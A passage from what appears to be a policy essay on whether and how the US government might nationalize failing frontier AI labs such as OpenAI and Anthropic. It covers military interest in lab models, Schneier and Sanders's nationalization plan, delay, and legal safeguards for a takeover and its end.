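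If a model offered a decisive military lead, the government would be more interested in using it than in restraining it. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed at the end of November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing. If a later model found a practical one, intelligence agencies would want exclusive access and would not want the lab to publish the method or sell the model.

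Safety reviews and charity law were not designed to stop a government from using a model. A lab could refuse to allow it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a court might be less sympathetic to the lab if a rival country were close behind in AI. Military contracts and priority orders could give the state what it wanted while the owners kept their shares. The most useful limits would be laws on what the military may do with AI, because these would bind the government whether or not it owned the lab.

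A bankrupt lab might lay off its security staff while its creditors looked for a buyer for its assets, including the model weights. The government can already block a foreign buyer on national security grounds. With a golden share, it could also block a careless American buyer, and a binding security standard could apply to whoever bought the weights. Evaluators would be useful only if somebody paid to keep the lab open. A government that already owned part of the lab would have a further reason to rescue it.

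In June, Fortune (2026) suggested that the government's voluntary reviews and talks about stakes might lead to a giant taxpayer investment in unprofitable companies.

### A plan to nationalize failed labs

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to be ready in case OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the business may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and outdated within months, and free competitors are only slightly behind. They propose that Congress turn the two labs into public agencies if investors give up on them.

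The plan splits each company in two. Researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, under closer oversight by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would own the data centers and charge regulated fees, as water and electricity utilities do. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers' pay would move toward civil-service levels. The agencies would stop duplicating each other's training runs and drop the goal of replacing people with AGI.

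Buying a failed company would avoid most of the compensation problem, and ending the contest between two leading labs could help safety, but Google, Meta and xAI would still be competing. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to become open. If that means publishing the weights, the state could no longer protect them, which is one of the main reasons for state control.

Schneier and Sanders's economic argument also weakens their case for a rescue. If free models are nearly as good, the government could run those models without taking on two failed companies. It might still want the researchers, but many would leave if their pay fell that far, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would.

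The rescue might also be expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. About 80 percent of that, or $414 billion, can't be canceled, which is more than eight times what the government spent on GM. A bankruptcy court could let the company abandon many of these contracts, but its suppliers would then lose money and might ask for help themselves.

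For now, investors are willing to buy Anthropic's shares. In November they paid more than its target price, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen over 11 percent since early October. But one successful share sale doesn't prove that the business will last, and a plan for its failure is more useful if it is made before anyone needs it.

Government pressure could itself cause a lab to fail financially. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, imagines how. The Pentagon makes a lab remove its model's restrictions, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors start to worry about politics, so the lab can't raise enough money to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. By the time the government has control, the lab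 has fallen behind.

jhallard presents this as a thought experiment. Anthropic's experience in 2026 didn't follow it, though a judge had suspended most of the measures against the company.

### Is delay worth having?

Even if a takeover is coming, a later one could be better. Safety researchers would have more time to learn how to detect hidden goals in a model or keep it under control. Congress could write limits on surveillance and military use before it gave officials command of the labs. People would also learn more about how dangerous the technology is, and might decide a takeover isn't needed.

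The value of a delay depends on how the time is used. The Federal Aviation Administration still hadn't finished certifying screening companies after five years. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, Congress had passed no new AI law. If labs spent a year building much stronger models while safety methods barely improved, the government would face a harder problem than it started with.

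Delay also changes what a takeover would involve. Buying a lab has become more expensive, since OpenAI now wants a valuation almost 50 percent higher than in March 2026. But control may become easier. jhallard points out that researchers can resist a government by leaving, but labs are trying to automate as much of the researchers' work as they can. A lab run by 15 executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run.

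This would help a government take over a lab without wrecking it, but people could no longer count on staff to refuse unlawful orders. The checks that now depend on staff walking out would have to be replaced by legal ones before the staff were gone. Congress could, for example, let an independent inspector see every instruction that officials gave to a lab's AI systems, and require a judge's approval for some of them.

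Congress could also decide in advance how a takeover would work. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control and sold most of the bank to a competitor in just over two weeks, because it had the staff, money and legal powers ready. A similar law for labs could specify who guards the weights, which training runs must stop and who pays the employees. The law would make a takeover easier, and some officials might be tempted to use it too early. Congress could make that less likely by requiring a court to confirm the emergency within days.

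The law should also set a deadline for the government to give up control. Congress set one for the railroads, whose owners got them back after 26 months, but none for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government has controlled for 18 years.
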